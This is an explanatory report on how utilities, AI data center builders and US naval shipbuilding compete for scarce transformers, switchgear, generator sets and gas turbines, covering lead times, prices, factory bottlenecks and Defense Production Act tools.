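# When military procurement and AI data centers compete for scarce electrical equipment

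## Transformers, switchgear and generators, and who buys them

Turbines and generators produce electricity, transformers change its voltage, and switchgear routes it and cuts it off when something fails. This equipment has been scarce in the United States since the early 2020s. Electric utilities need it for the grid, technology companies for the data centers that train and run AI models, and the armed forces need some of it for ships and bases. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, lets the federal government move some orders ahead of others, decide who gets scarce goods, or pay for more factories.

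Suppose that a factory making medium-voltage switchgear has one free production slot next spring. A utility wants it for a substation that will serve a hospital and several thousand homes. A data center builder wants it for a hall already under construction and offers to pay extra. A shipyard wants it for a warship's electrical plant. The factory's managers can normally choose among them, and will probably consider price, which buyers are longtime customers, and how much special engineering the Navy's version needs. But if the shipyard's order carries a priority rating, the factory is legally required to serve it first.

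The factory is invented, but utilities and data center builders routinely compete for equipment. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* describes them seeking the same production slots in 2026, with some utilities paying to reserve places before their projects are approved. GE Vernova, one of the largest American manufacturers, makes gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that its chief executive described an increasingly diverse set of customers that includes data centers. The military's purchases overlap less with those of utilities and data centers, and the overlap varies by type of equipment.

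### From the power plant to the server rack

In a gas-fired power plant, a turbine spins a generator, which typically produces electricity at 10 to 25 kilovolts (kV). A generator step-up transformer at the plant then raises the voltage, often to several hundred kilovolts, to reduce losses over long distances. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current. Sending the same power down the same line at ten times the voltage therefore takes a tenth of the current and wastes about a hundredth as much energy.

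A transformer changes voltage using two coils of copper wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates an alternating magnetic field in the core, which induces a voltage in the other coil. The two voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so a second coil with ten times as many turns delivers ten times the voltage. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which carries the magnetic field with little loss. Few mills make this steel, which is one cause of the shortage.

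A substation at the other end of the transmission line uses a large power transformer to bring the voltage back down. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to data center hardware, gives 138 kV to 13.8 kV as the typical step for a data center. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one to order.

The next piece of equipment is medium-voltage switchgear, a row of metal cabinets holding circuit breakers and switches. When a cable shorts out, a breaker opens within a fraction of a second and isolates the fault, so the rest of the site keeps running. Technicians also use switchgear to disconnect a section safely before working on it. After the switchgear, distribution transformers lower the voltage again, to 480 volts in many large American buildings and to 120 and 240 volts for houses. They are the gray cylinders on poles and the green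 boxes on concrete pads. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske estimate in *Transformer troubles* that they make up nearly 98 percent of US transformer demand by number of units. Unit totals therefore mostly reflect these small transformers, while the very long waits are mostly for the other 2 percent.

Inside a data center, power passes through low-voltage switchgear, then an uninterruptible power supply (a bank of batteries with electronics), then distribution units to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use. If the grid fails, the batteries carry the load for the short time the backup generator sets take to start. A generator set is a large engine, usually diesel, that drives a generator. Large sites can need hundreds of them. For one campus in Richmond County, North Carolina, Amazon has applied for permits for 588 permanent diesel units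 and 57 temporary ones to run until the grid connection is ready, according to Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm.

Some data center builders also put a power plant on the site, which places them in the queue for gas turbines. They order the large turbines that utilities buy, as well as aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines and navies also use to propel warships.

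### Three groups of buyers

Utilities buy switchgear and every kind of transformer because they have to serve everyone in their territory and replace equipment that wears out or blows down. Thomas and his co-writers cite a 2024 Energy Department study which found that 55 percent of the distribution transformers in service, about 40 million, were more than 33 years old. When equipment arrives late, utilities spend money on assets they can't use. Dunlop, a company president, has seen finished transmission lines waiting for equipment (Dunlop 2026, *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*). Customers eventually bear these costs. Catherine Jereza, who runs the Energy Department's Office of Electricity, says in *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* (2026) that they also pay for higher transformer prices. Dunlop points out that the average household price of electricity rose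 about 7 percent, from 17.03 to 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The equipment shortage can account for only part of that increase, because fuel, storm repairs and new construction also affect bills.

The shortage delays data center builders, above all the hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centers), who value time more than money. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the construction of a data center at roughly two years, while the average large power transformer takes almost two and a half to arrive. A developer who orders the transformer on the day construction starts will have a finished building without power for about six months, while the AI chips meant for it lose value as newer ones come out. Buyers therefore order early.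 Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the Microsoft contract that they will serve. The Next Web cites analyses in which up to half of planned US data center projects have been delayed or cancelled. That figure also includes projects held up by missing grid connections and other problems, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the equipment shortage.

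These builders also compete with utilities indirectly. Their buildings mostly need switchgear, distribution transformers and generators, but each new campus adds load to the grid, and the utility then needs more large power transformers to carry it.

The armed forces and their contractors make up the third group. They buy generators, switchgear and turbines for ships, and transformers for bases and weapons plants, usually in small numbers and to demanding specifications. When this equipment is late, a ship stays in the yard longer, which adds to the yard's overhead costs, and an older ship has to stay in service, though no revenue is lost. A shipbuilder on a fixed budget can't easily outbid a hyperscaler, which is much of the reason that military buyers have a legal way to get their orders filled first.

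### Lead times and prices

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the equipment. Most of the commonly cited figures come from one survey from the second quarter of 2025, which appears in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Others, including the law firm Foley & Lardner, were still repeating those figures in 2026, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

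Two trackers are more recent. *Supply chain*, from the construction consultancy Linesight, combines the firm's own market data with a supplier survey from the second quarter of 2026. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* summarizes a more optimistic account that the research firm Rystad Energy published the same year. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association also gave Utility Dive an estimate for distribution transformers in April 2026.

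| Equipment | Wait | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers, US | 143 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large power transformers, US | 128 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large power transformers, Europe and North America | 2–3 years, in some cases 3–6 | 2026 | Power Peak Digest, from Rystad |
| Three-phase pad-mounted distribution transformers, US | 46 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
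| Single-phase pad-mounted distribution transformers, US | 24 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Distribution transformers, US | a year or more | April 2026 | Utility Dive, from the manufacturers' association |
| Switchgear, US | 44 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear, Americas | low 30s to 40 weeks | 2026 | Linesight |
| Standard medium-voltage switchgear | 24–32 weeks | 2026 | Power Peak Digest, from Rystad |
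| Large generator sets, Americas | 100–105 weeks | early 2026 | Linesight |
| Large gas turbines | reservations for 2031 delivery | July 2026 | Martucci |

The sources on large power transformers differ less than they seem to, because Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks is an average and the other figures are for the longest waits. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* gives waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, and Dunlop repeats a four-year figure from the consultancy PwC. In November 2026 Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* put the wait at more than three years for some orders.

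Rystad's analysts think lead times have largely stopped growing and could start to ease within a year, but The Next Web reports that few in the industry expect relief before 2030. Lead times also depend on the manufacturer. According to Rystad, the Chinese maker JSHP Transformer has delivered very large 765 kV units to the United States in a year, while some European and American factories quote three to six years. How long a buyer waits therefore depends partly on which countries it is willing, or allowed, to buy from.

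Distribution transformers are easier to get than large ones, though their average lead times fluctuate. Wood Mackenzie's average for three-phase pad-mounted units, which serve commercial buildings, rose from 30 weeks to 46 in one quarter. The manufacturers' association estimates a year or more, longer than either Wood Mackenzie average, but it also reported recent improvement.

Thomas and his co-writers find that between 2019 and 2025 unit costs rose 77 percent for power transformers, 45 percent for step-up units and 78 to 95 percent for distribution transformers. The IEA's estimate for power transformers is close, at about 75 percent in real terms since 2019. Jereza writes that some transformers cost four to nine times what they did five years earlier. That may well be true of particular models, but the average increases are far smaller. Most of the increase came before 2023. Wood Mackenzie's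 index for power transformers rose only 15 percent between January 2023 and 2025, and Rystad puts the average rise for transformers and switchgear during 2025 at 1 to 3 percent.

Recent European contracts for transformers of 50 to 100 MVA (megavolt-amperes, roughly the megawatts a transformer can carry) ran at $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, or about $3 million to $3.5 million for a 100 MVA unit. Smaller transformers cost more per MVA. Wood Mackenzie gives a base price of $1.28 million for a 20 MVA unit made in the United States, or $64,000 per MVA.

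Wood Mackenzie and Rystad both estimate that medium-voltage switchgear prices have risen by around half since 2020 or 2021, but estimates of lead times differ widely. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives lead times of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America, more than double Rystad's range. McKinsey's figure is again a worst case, while Rystad's range covers standard models, so a buyer with an unusual specification should probably plan around the longer estimate.

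Lead times for generator sets depend mostly on size. Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026*, a dealer's guide, lists standby diesel units of up to 600 kW at 12 to 30 weeks. Data centers want much larger units, for which Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues, writing for Hunterbrook Media, report waits of up to 107 weeks at Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce. An affiliated fund had bet on Generac, a rival of those three manufacturers, which is a reason for caution, but the figure matches Linesight's two years. Generac says it can deliver large sets in 30 to 50 weeks, according to Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*. Dollar prices are hard to find. Linesight's global cost index, which covers the main types of data center equipment, rises by 8 to 19 percent from early 2024 to the end of 2026, with the last part of that period forecast.

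Gas turbines have the longest queue. GE Vernova (2026) reported in October that its orders and slot reservations had grown from 116 to 122 gigawatts in three months. In April 2026 Wood Mackenzie put lead times at six years. Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs*, which draws on the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives lead times of more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for small ones.

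Published turbine prices differ widely, probably because some cover only the turbine and others the whole plant. Wood Mackenzie expects $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level. EPRI's average price goes from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Utility Dive reported that in October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive accepted an analyst's figure of $2,500 as a fair picture of US orders. Wood Mackenzie's analyst says the turbine makes up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, the efficient type that also uses the turbine's waste heat. If $600 is 20 to 30 percent, the whole plant costs $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, which is EPRI's range.

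### Priority, allocation and subsidy

Governments can do three quite different things about a queue like this. Take the switchgear factory again.

Priority means putting an order first. The shipyard's order takes next spring's production slot, and the utility's and the data center builder's orders each move back one place. The factory still makes the same amount of switchgear, and no one loses the right to buy it.

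Allocation, or rationing, means deciding who gets what. An official might reserve half of a factory's output for utilities, or cap how much data centers can buy, regardless of who ordered first or offered the most. Allocation goes much further than priority because it can exclude a buyer entirely.

A subsidy pays for more supply, through a grant or loan for a second production line or a promise to buy what the line produces. It takes nothing from anyone in the queue, but a new line would come much too late for next spring.

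The Defense Production Act provides for priorities, allocations and subsidies. Title I covers the first two, and under it the Commerce Department runs a system of ratings, DO and the higher DX, that puts some orders ahead of others. Title III covers subsidies, which include purchases, purchase commitments, loans, and equipment for private factories. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. The original act's titles on requisitioning property and on wage and price controls have lapsed. In the act, "national defense" covers more than weapons. Congress declared energy a strategic material in 1980 and added the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003, so a substation, and conceivably a data center, can come under a law written for the Korean War. In April 2026, President Trump invoked section 303, part of Title III, for grid equipment. That section lets the government spend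 money on new supply but does not let it reorder a factory's queue.

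## Why factories cannot catch up, and how buyers secure a place in the queue

Even with enough money, manufacturers cannot quickly increase production of large power transformers. They need workers who can wind coils by hand, room-sized ovens, a high-voltage test hall, and a special steel that only one American company makes. Adding any one of these helps only until another runs short.

A small shortfall in output also adds up to a long wait over several years. Suppose a plant builds 100 transformers a year and receives 120 orders a year. The backlog grows by 20 units annually, so after five years a new customer waits a year longer than customers did at the start. If the plant then raises output to 120 a year, the backlog stops growing, but new customers still wait ten months longer than the early ones did. The wait shrinks only once output exceeds new orders, so lead times can stay long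 well after new factories open.

### How a large power transformer is made

A transformer buyer specifies the voltages, power, acceptable energy losses and often the dimensions of the site. The manufacturer's engineers then design the core, coils and cooling. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, puts the number of transformer types at more than 80,000. With that much variety, engineers have to design many units from scratch, and factories can't build large ones for stock. A repeat order skips most of the design work.

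The core consists of thousands of sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick. The changing magnetic field creates stray currents that waste energy as heat, and thin, insulated sheets limit these currents. Machines cut the sheets, and workers stack them with staggered joints.

Winders wrap paper-insulated copper around a cylinder, with spacers that leave channels for cooling oil. One coil for a large transformer can take weeks. The winders have to keep the tension even, because a short circuit pushes hard on the coils and may move a loose turn. New winders take a long time to train, and RMI reports that manufacturers name shortages of technical workers among the largest obstacles to expansion.

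Crews then lower the coils onto the core and dry the whole assembly in an oven. The paper and pressboard insulation absorbs water from the air, which weakens it. Transformers Magazine's *Vapor phase transformer drying* gives the insulation's usual moisture content on arrival as about 5 percent and the target as less than 0.5 percent, so the oven must remove some 45 liters of water per metric ton of insulation. Your Electrical Guide, a tutorial site, says the older hot-air method may take more than seven days for a 220 kV unit. Most large plants now use kerosene vapor, which heats the assembly faster and more evenly. The second part of *Vapor phase transformer drying* says this method suits a factory much better than a substation, partly because leftover kerosene can affect the transformer's oil. A manufacturer with a busy oven therefore can't use the same method to finish drying transformers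 on site.

Virginia Transformer, an American manufacturer, has three of these ovens for large units at its plant in Rincon, Georgia. If, for illustration, each load took a week, the three ovens could dry at most 156 loads a year, no matter how many coils the winders finished.

After drying, workers lower the assembly into a steel tank, fill it with oil under vacuum and fit the bushings, insulated posts that carry current through the tank wall. In the test hall, engineers apply voltages well above the working level, including pulses that imitate lightning. If a unit fails, the crew has to open it, repair it and dry it again, which takes oven time from another order. Catching faults early avoids this rework, and Prolec GE Waukesha (2024), another manufacturer, lists critical quality points for every stage from the winding wire to the final test. The finished transformer travels by special railcar,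 barge or heavy truck. Permits and route surveys can add weeks, but transport rarely limits how many units a factory can build.

A transformer takes months to build, but when buyers wait two years or more, most of that time passes before work begins. A plant's capacity for winding, drying and testing limits how many transformers it can build. Plants also rely on outside suppliers for core steel and bushings, and a shortage of either can idle a plant that has plenty of winders.

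### The steel for the cores

Grain-oriented electrical steel is iron with about 3 percent silicon. Mills roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in one direction, along which it magnetizes easily. Making it requires tighter control at every stage than making ordinary carbon steel, according to AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer*. In a survey of manufacturers by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), this steel made up about 25 percent of the cost of producing a transformer.

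Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of core steel. It got the business when it bought the steelmaker AK Steel in 2020. The company's chief executive told S&P Global (2021) that AK Steel had been ready to shut the mill in Butler, Pennsylvania, and that he reversed the decision. If the mill had closed, the United States would have entered the shortage with no domestic core steel.

*America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) counts core steel among the chief bottlenecks and argues that the country makes the wrong kind. Imports fill part of the gap. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that Japanese and South Korean mills kept selling to American buyers despite a 25 percent tariff, and that Asian producers also sent steel to Mexico and Canada, where local firms cut it into cores for US customers. That route avoids the tariff, and it means that an American-made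 transformer may contain a core cut in Mexico from Asian steel.

Production of transformer core steel looks unlikely to expand without higher prices. Benjamin Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Utility Dive that the steel is hard to make and the market for it is small, so new capacity depends on a supplier willing to take the risk. RMI finds that recent investment has gone mainly into final assembly and has done little for steel, copper or aluminum. One American company makes amorphous metal, an alternative core material, but using it widely would mean redesigning transformers and retooling the plants that build them.

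### Switchgear and gas turbines

Manufacturers can expand switchgear production more easily than transformer production. Workers bend sheet metal into cabinets, bolt in copper bars, install circuit breakers and protective relays, then wire and test the assembly. No step needs a giant oven. The limits are engineers' time, because most lineups follow a customer's own drawings, and the supply of breakers, whose contacts sit in sealed vacuum bottles from specialist factories. *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that the South Korean company LS Electric's switchgear revenue rose 120 percent in a year. Higher prices and sales outside the United States account for some of that, but a transformer plant could hardly double its output in a year.

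Gas turbines are much harder to make. In a large modern turbine, the gas reaching the first rows of blades is hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal. The blades survive because they have a heat-resistant coating and are hollow, so air from the compressor can cool them from inside. In the hottest rows, each blade may be a single crystal of nickel alloy, without the internal boundaries where hot metal slowly stretches and cracks.

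To make a turbine blade, a foundry molds wax around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, builds a ceramic shell around the wax, melts the wax out and pours in the metal. The casting cools slowly from one end so that the crystal grows in one direction, and a chemical bath then dissolves the core. Inspectors reject many castings. A new foundry can take years to lower its reject rate and win a turbine maker's approval.

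Few companies can do this at scale. The two best known in the United States, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, also cast blades for jet engines, a business that is growing too. GE Aerospace (2025), an engine maker once part of the same company as GE Vernova, reported third-quarter revenue 26 percent higher than a year earlier, on strong deliveries of spare parts, new engines and military products. This growth makes spare foundry capacity unlikely, though it doesn't prove that power turbines are losing castings to airliners. Aeroderivative turbines compete most directly with aircraft for castings because they are built around a jet engine's core.

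*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all raising turbine output, and that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market. A fourth supplier gives buyers more choice, but it adds less to total output if it has to order blades from the same foundries.

### Why manufacturers hesitate

A transformer plant takes several years to build and staff with trained workers, and its owner needs decades of sales to justify it. Data center developers have not yet ordered transformers for 2040. Boucher said in 2025 that a manufacturer ran little risk of losing money in the next two or three years, but a plant takes much longer than that to pay for itself.

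Older managers have seen demand collapse before. American orders for gas turbines boomed around 2000 and then collapsed. In December 2017, after another fall in demand, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in the power business that is now part of GE Vernova. RMI and Utility Dive both describe transformer makers as cautious because they remember past booms and busts. In July 2024, Cleveland-Cliffs announced a distribution transformer plant in Weirton, West Virginia, that would employ up to 600 laid-off steelworkers. Less than a year later it dropped the plan as outside its core business. If the country's only maker of core steel saw too little profit in transformers during a shortage, other companies had reason to hesitate to invest.

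Manufacturers also worry about foreign competition. RMI estimates that American-made transformers cost 10 to 25 percent more than imported ones. Buyers willingly pay the difference while imports are slow to arrive, but they may stop once the queue clears.

Manufacturers also benefit from a shortage because they can charge more. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of a Datacenter Dynamics report, says GE Vernova expects its average turbine price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. A company that can raise prices this much loses little by expanding slowly, and it avoids the risk of adding capacity for orders that may not come.

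Demand may already be cooling a little. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October that turbine orders and slot reservations had slowed. Their combined total grew by 16 gigawatts in the second quarter and 6 in the third, though the company still expected it to reach at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year. Some earlier orders may have been precautionary, since buyers who fear a long queue have a reason to join it early.

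### The factories now on the way

Manufacturers are expanding anyway. Industrial Info Resources counts about $2 billion of projects in *Investments in U.S. Transformer Manufacturing Aim to Meet Surging Demand*. Busse (2026) reports in *As electricity demand soars, Virginia's power transformer industry is booming* that expanding companies are adding thousands of jobs in that state alone.

Hitachi Energy, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, started construction on a large project at South Boston, Virginia, in June (Pattanaik, *Hitachi Energy begins construction of US power transformer facility*, 2026). In September it announced a second, a plant at Gallman, Mississippi (Pattanaik, *Hitachi Energy to build $528m transformer plant in Mississippi, US*, 2026). The Mississippi plant will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA (Walton, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*,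 2026). Data center substations and ordinary utility substations both use transformers in that range.

GE Vernova is adding capacity by expanding a plant and buying other manufacturers. It is spending $34.5 million on a Louisiana transformer plant (Lutz, *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*, 2026). In 2025 it agreed to take full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE, which had put about $300 million into plants in the United States and Mexico (earnings call summary in StatementDog, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). It is also buying Trench Group, which makes bushings and coils, for $9 billion (MarineLink, *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova*, 2026). That is more than four times the value of all the transformer projects that Industrial Info Resources counts. GE Vernova (2026) is the source for the company's turbine plans.

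| Manufacturer | Project | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM and VanTran | 430,000-square-foot transformer plant, central Texas | opened 2025 | Utility Dive |
| HD Hyundai Electric | Second Alabama plant; about 50% more extra-high-voltage transformer capacity | complete April 2027 | Lee |
| Siemens Energy | First US high-voltage transformer plant, North Carolina, $150 million | 2027 | Utility Dive, RMI |
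| Trench | 765 kV equipment, Charlotte, North Carolina | production from late 2027 | MarineLink |
| Prolec GE | Plants in the US and Mexico, about $300 million | spending peaks 2026, for revenue in 2028 | StatementDog |
| Hitachi Energy | Power transformer plant, South Boston, Virginia | construction began June 2026 | Pattanaik |
| Hitachi Energy | Transformer plant, Gallman, Mississippi, $528 million | announced September 2026 | Pattanaik |
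| Hyosung Heavy Industries | Memphis transformer plant, $300 million in total | expansion under way | Lee |
| LS Electric | Utah switchgear plant and Texas campus, $240 million | by 2030 | Lee |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines: 20 GW a year, then 24, then 30 | 2026, 2028, 2030 | GE Vernova |

Most of the additional transformers will arrive from 2027 onward, and new plants need time to reach full production. Boucher called the projects of 2025 a drop in the bucket compared with what the country would need to supply itself. RMI estimates that American factories met only about 20 percent of the demand for large power transformers in 2025. The shortage could end while the country still relies on imports, but RMI expects supply to fall short until at least 2030.

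### How buyers reserve a production slot

Turbine buyers typically secure a place in the queue with a slot reservation agreement. They pay a fee, usually nonrefundable, for a delivery date, and turn the reservation into a firm order once the design and financing are ready. The fee protects the factory if the project is canceled, but it also favors buyers who can afford to lose it. GE Vernova's management said in October 2025 that new reservations carried higher prices and margins than the orders already in its backlog, according to StatementDog.

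Under a framework agreement, a large customer commits to buy a certain volume over several years, often at prices that follow the cost of copper and steel, and the manufacturer reserves capacity for those orders. Each order draws on that capacity, so the customer doesn't have to join the back of the queue.

Standard designs make a buyer more attractive to a factory, whatever price it offers. A customer that orders one design thirty times saves the factory most of the engineering, lets it buy materials in bulk and gives winders a job they already know. Hyperscalers can do this easily because they build similar halls repeatedly. Power plant developers are doing the same. Patel (2026), in *Is the Power Project Crunch Upending the Owner—EPC Model?*, describes contractors joining projects earlier and a move toward repeatable designs.

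Bulk orders combine all these advantages. Lee reports that HD Hyundai Electric signed a contract worth about $837 million with a global technology company in July 2026, roughly half for power equipment and half for distribution equipment. At the price of recent European contracts, the power half would buy more than 120 transformers of 100 MVA if spent on nothing else. LS Electric announced two data center contracts in October, each worth more than $120 million.

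### A hyperscaler, a big utility and a small one

A hyperscaler can sign such a contract on its own authority. It has the cash, it expects to use the equipment elsewhere if a site falls through, and no regulator reviews the price.

A large investor-owned utility also buys in volume, and manufacturers value it as a customer that will still be ordering in thirty years. But it recovers its spending through rates that a state commission approves, often after the equipment is in service, and the commission can refuse costs it considers imprudent. Shareholders earn a return on approved capital spending, so high prices don't necessarily hurt them, but they can lose money if the utility pays a nonrefundable fee for a substation that the commission later rejects. Some utilities now accept that risk, and some place orders five years ahead, according to Alimento, though few can predict their needs that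 far out.

A small cooperative or city-owned utility may buy a substation transformer only once every several years. It cannot offer manufacturers large orders, and its specification may match nobody else's. A city utility often has to take sealed bids, a process that can last longer than the manufacturer's quotation is valid. Small utilities can join a buying group, borrow a spare from a neighbor or buy a reconditioned unit. Utilities cause some of the difficulty themselves, because they often buy only from approved suppliers and are slow to approve new ones. RMI suggests that federal officials introduce them to manufacturers in countries that still have spare capacity.

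### What a month's delay costs

An AI data center that draws 100 megawatts might cost $3 billion for chips and servers and another $1 billion for buildings, cooling and electrical systems. These are round figures, but of the right order of magnitude for 2026. The data center would need two 100 MVA transformers, one of them a spare, at about $3.5 million each, or $7 million together.

Chips that arrive before the transformers lose value in the warehouse. Spread evenly over a five-year life, $3 billion is $50 million a month, seven times the price of both transformers combined. The loss is probably higher, because this leaves out interest and lost sales.

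A careful builder would postpone the chips or send them to another site, leaving only the $1 billion building idle. At a cost of capital of 8 percent a year, that costs $80 million a year, or $6.7 million a month, which is still about the price of the two transformers. Even then, the builder could pay double to get the transformers a month sooner and nearly break even. To avoid a six-month delay, a sensible premium ranges from $40 million to $300 million.

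Suppose a utility has a $50 million substation waiting for the same transformer. At 7 percent a year, the money tied up in the substation costs about $290,000 a month, so the utility would lose money by paying an extra $3.5 million for delivery a month sooner. The delay may cost the homes and businesses that the substation would serve far more, but the utility doesn't count that cost in its bid. A factory that sells to the highest bidder will therefore serve the customer with the most expensive idle assets, even if another customer's delay would do more harm.

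Bob Ricci, who founded the American switchgear maker DVM, told Utility Dive that an Asian competitor might charge 15 percent less but deliver two months late. On $10 million of switchgear, the buyer would save $1.5 million but lose about $13 million to the delay in the cheaper case above. Ricci has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the calculation supports it.

Buyers can't always get equipment sooner by outbidding others. Manufacturers don't auction each production slot, many slots are already under contract, and a company that dropped its utility customers for data centers would regret it if data center demand later collapsed. Extra money can buy open slots, overtime, and perhaps another buyer's reservation.

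### Who has been displaced

A buyer has been displaced if its equipment arrives later or costs more because someone else bought ahead of it. There is good evidence of higher prices but weaker evidence of lost production slots.

Data centers have become much bigger customers. Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova's electrical equipment business took $600 million of hyperscale orders in 2024 and $900 million in roughly the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the company's data center orders passed $5 billion. Its factories did not grow eightfold over that period, so some of that equipment has to take capacity other customers would have used or sit ahead of their orders in the backlog.

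Smaller buyers do report trouble. Kenneth Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, says in Fastmarkets' *US construction slowed by difficulties to source electrical steel* that builders are quoted a long lead time for a transformer, then told of a further delay when delivery is close. A buyer without a firm slot would expect such delays, but Simonson was speaking in April 2024, when data center orders were far smaller, and the article attributes the problem to a shortage of steel. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that waits for high-voltage transformers averaged three years, but we can't tell from an average which buyers were served first.

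Other buyers also added to demand. Boucher said renewable energy projects had hugely boosted transformer demand over the preceding five years, and Ricci mentioned drug makers, chip plants and the oil and gas industry. ServerNews reports that data center operators made up about 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas turbine customers. None of these accounts identifies a utility that lost a specific slot to a specific data center. It is fair to infer from the orders and prices that data centers displaced utilities, but the extent is unknown.

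### Do data center orders pay for everyone's factories?

Early orders from rich customers could eventually help other buyers by persuading manufacturers to build plants that will also supply utilities. There is some evidence for this, since Lee attributes the Korean companies' American expansions to demand from technology companies building data centers. Deposits also give manufacturers cash. GE Vernova's operations generated $5.5 billion in cash in the second quarter of 2026, when its net income was $0.6 billion, and customers' advance payments probably explain much of the difference.

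Not all of the cash goes into factories. GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of the year, and buying Trench mainly changes who owns existing plants. Some new products, such as the battery-backed power systems GE Vernova has agreed to supply to a hyperscaler, will be of little use to utilities. But Hitachi's Mississippi transformers and HD Hyundai's 765 kV units will suit the grid.

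Turbines offer the clearest test, because GE Vernova has published its planned output. Suppose that output would have stayed at 20 gigawatts a year without data centers, and that data centers take a fifth of each year's production. Other customers then receive about 17.6 gigawatts in 2027 (assuming output of 22) and 19.2 in 2028, less than the 20 they would have had. They receive 21.6 in 2029, with output at 27, and 24 in 2030. Counting from 2027, they recover their early losses in the first half of 2030 and are ahead after that.

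The result depends heavily on the share of turbine capacity that goes to data centers. ServerNews's 20 percent is a share of customers, while data centers may take a larger or smaller share of the gigawatts, and many utilities now buy turbines mainly to supply data centers. If the true share is above a third, other customers will still get less in 2030, when output reaches 30 gigawatts, than the 20 gigawatts produced in 2026. But the 2026 output already includes some expansion that data center demand encouraged, so the comparison may overstate the harm data centers do to other customers.

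Nobody has published a comparable schedule for transformers, and the case is weaker there because of the core steel. A new assembly plant adds to the country's supply only if it can get steel that another plant would not have used. That steel could come from more Japanese and South Korean imports or from a second American mill, which no one has so far offered to build.

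## Where naval shipbuilding draws on the same factories

The Navy needs hardly any core steel and few large power transformers, so it mostly avoids the longest queues. It competes with data center builders most directly for gas turbines, because American destroyers and some AI data centers run on versions of the same engine. For other equipment, the Navy and data centers may share only a supplier, a material or a pool of workers. Shipyards and bases also buy ordinary grid equipment, like other large electricity customers.

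### One engine for destroyers and data centers

About fifty years ago, when the Navy wanted to replace the steam plants in its surface ships, General Electric's engineers offered a version of the CF6 airliner engine that became the LM2500. Steve Rogers, a marketing director at GE Aerospace, gives this account in Massie's *Tested, Tried, and True* (2025), a company interview. The LM2500's core, like a jet engine's, compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses part of the energy to keep the compressor turning. The hot gas leaving the core spins a separate power turbine, which turns a ship's propeller shaft through gears or, on land, drives a generator.

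An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the Navy's main surface warship, has four LM2500s. GE Aerospace (2025) counts 296 of them on 74 destroyers. In December 2025 the company announced an order for eight more, enough for two ships. American Machinist's *GE Supplying Engines for USN Combat Ships* (2026) reported another order for eight in November 2026.

By then a single data center developer, Crusoe, had ordered 29 land-based units of the same family, which GE Vernova sells as the LM2500XPRESS. GE Vernova booked 19 of them in June 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). The first 10 date from December 2024, and the 29 units have a combined output of almost 1 gigawatt (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova Delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Packages*). According to Tom's Hardware, they will provide temporary power for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project in Texas.

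| Buyer | LM2500 engines | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, for AI data centers | 10 | booked December 2024 | Turbomachinery Magazine |
| Crusoe, for AI data centers | 19 | booked June 2025 | GE Vernova |
| US Navy, destroyers DDG 145 and 146 | 8 | announced December 2025 | GE Aerospace |
| US Navy, destroyers DDG 147 and 149 | 8 | reported November 2026 | American Machinist |

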